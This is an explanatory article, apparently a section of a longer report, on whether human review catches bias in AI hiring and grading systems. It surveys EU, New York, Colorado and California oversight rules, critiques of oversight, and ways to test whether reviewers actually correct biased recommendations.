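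Bias can also move someone out of the range that gets reviewed. Suppose an employer advances everyone who scores above 82, rejects everyone below 78 and has a recruiter read the rest. If bias lowers a woman's score from 79 to 76, she is rejected without the human review that a man with the same record would get. The employer can detect this by also having recruiters read a random sample of the automatic rejections without seeing the scores.

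A second reviewer can catch mistakes the first one missed. Having both judge the case independently prevents the second from copying the first, but it doubles the work. Two reviewers who share a stereotype may still agree on a biased decision, so a second review doesn't replace comparing decisions between groups.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or grade students. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because technical standards weren't ready. Most of those standards are still unfinished. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated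 products.

*Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Only certain biometric identification systems require confirmation by two people.

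*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests don't easily cover this requirement. An inspector can check for an override button, but checking whether a recruiter remains aware of automation bias is much harder. Even awareness may not be enough, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed discriminatory advice despite a warning.

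Elsewhere, the Act does require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in the data they use to develop them. To measure a gap between groups, though, an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, and EU law restricts the use of data on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, lets more organizations use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. These organizations now include employers that use a high-risk system, but the new provision doesn't require employers to test for bias.

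### New York, Colorado and California

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a comparison between groups instead of a review of each decision. Before an employer uses an automated tool to screen candidates or employees for promotion, an independent auditor must have tested it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach, and an audit can pool different jobs, which could hide disparities in some of them.

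A vendor's audit doesn't settle who is responsible for a biased result. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, a co-author of the Stanford study, says the legal exposure is the employer's. But vendors may be liable too. A federal judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law, in a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker who says companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 positions.

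Colorado has moved away from preventing group bias and toward individual rights. In May 2026, the state replaced its 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with SB 26-189. The new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It applies from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

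Under the new law, someone who loses an opportunity can ask for a "meaningful human review" where this is commercially reasonable. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, a trained reviewer with authority to change the decision must look at the underlying evidence, know the system's purpose, limits and main factors, and not simply default to its output. This review could help someone whose résumé the system misread, but it is much less likely to reveal bias, because the reviewer sees one rejected applicant and not the similar people who were accepted.

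Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on November 19 that make it harder for employers to claim that a person, rather than the AI, was in charge of a decision. If a recruiter looks at an AI score or ranking before or during a decision, the state presumes that the AI output influenced the result. An employer that disagrees needs evidence, for example of what else the recruiter considered and how much time they had.

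Critics disagree about whether Colorado's requirements are too strict or too weak. In comments on an October draft, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least a year to comply after the rules are final and complained that the state had not estimated the costs. The privacy group EPIC objects that many industries are exempt and that people can't sue companies that violate their rights.

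California's rules start on the same day but treat human review differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only when a business uses a system to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

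A California employer can exempt a hiring tool from these rules by adding a qualified reviewer, while Colorado law presumes that the tool mattered if a recruiter looks at its score. The evidence on how people respond to advice supports Colorado's presumption. A recruiter could meet all three of California's conditions and still follow a biased score.

### Does oversight legitimize flawed systems?

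Ben Green argued in 2022 that human oversight rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. The rules then give agencies a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system because it expects someone to check it, then blame that person when the check fails.

Green proposed shifting the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that it has evidence its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the decision. The sample-size calculation supports his argument where group bias is concerned. A policy can't rely on case-by-case reading to find a 2-point gap, because even a diligent and impartial reviewer can't detect one that way.

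*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives three reasons to keep people involved. People may correct errors and bias, they can be held responsible in a way that software can't, and they can respond to someone's circumstances. For example, a teacher who learns that a struggling student is caring for siblings can extend a deadline, while a system that applies the same standard to everyone would penalize the student.

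Only the first reason depends on reviewers being able to find bias. The other two can justify a right to human review even if the review does little to reduce gaps between groups. But holding reviewers responsible is fair only if they had a real chance to prevent the harm, and discretion can introduce new bias if a teacher is more sympathetic to some students than to others. Corrêa and colleagues also find that the AI Act only partly supports these aims; for example, it has no rules on how long oversight should last.

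The EDPS accepts much of Green's criticism and warns against using oversight to justify a defective system. It adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a practical way to intervene, the information to evaluate a decision, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as a commitment to fair treatment.

The report's cases show that human review can fail when even one condition is unmet. Robodebt staff could in theory override the system, but their targets pushed them to issue notices. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40% of students got lower results than their teachers had predicted. Disadvantaged students fared especially badly. An external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.

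Reviewers who meet all four conditions could still miss group bias if "information" means only the file they are reviewing. To detect it, they would also need selection rates by group and position, and results from paired audits. They would need the authority to suspend the system as well, because overriding one decision does not change the pattern.

An organization can test whether its oversight works before relying on it. Airport security software does something similar by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable times, then telling screeners whether they caught them. An employer could give recruiters practice batches of equally qualified candidates in which the AI's recommendations favor one group by a known amount. If the recommendations favor men by 10 points and the recruiters' final choices favor them by 9, the review has removed only a tenth of the bias.
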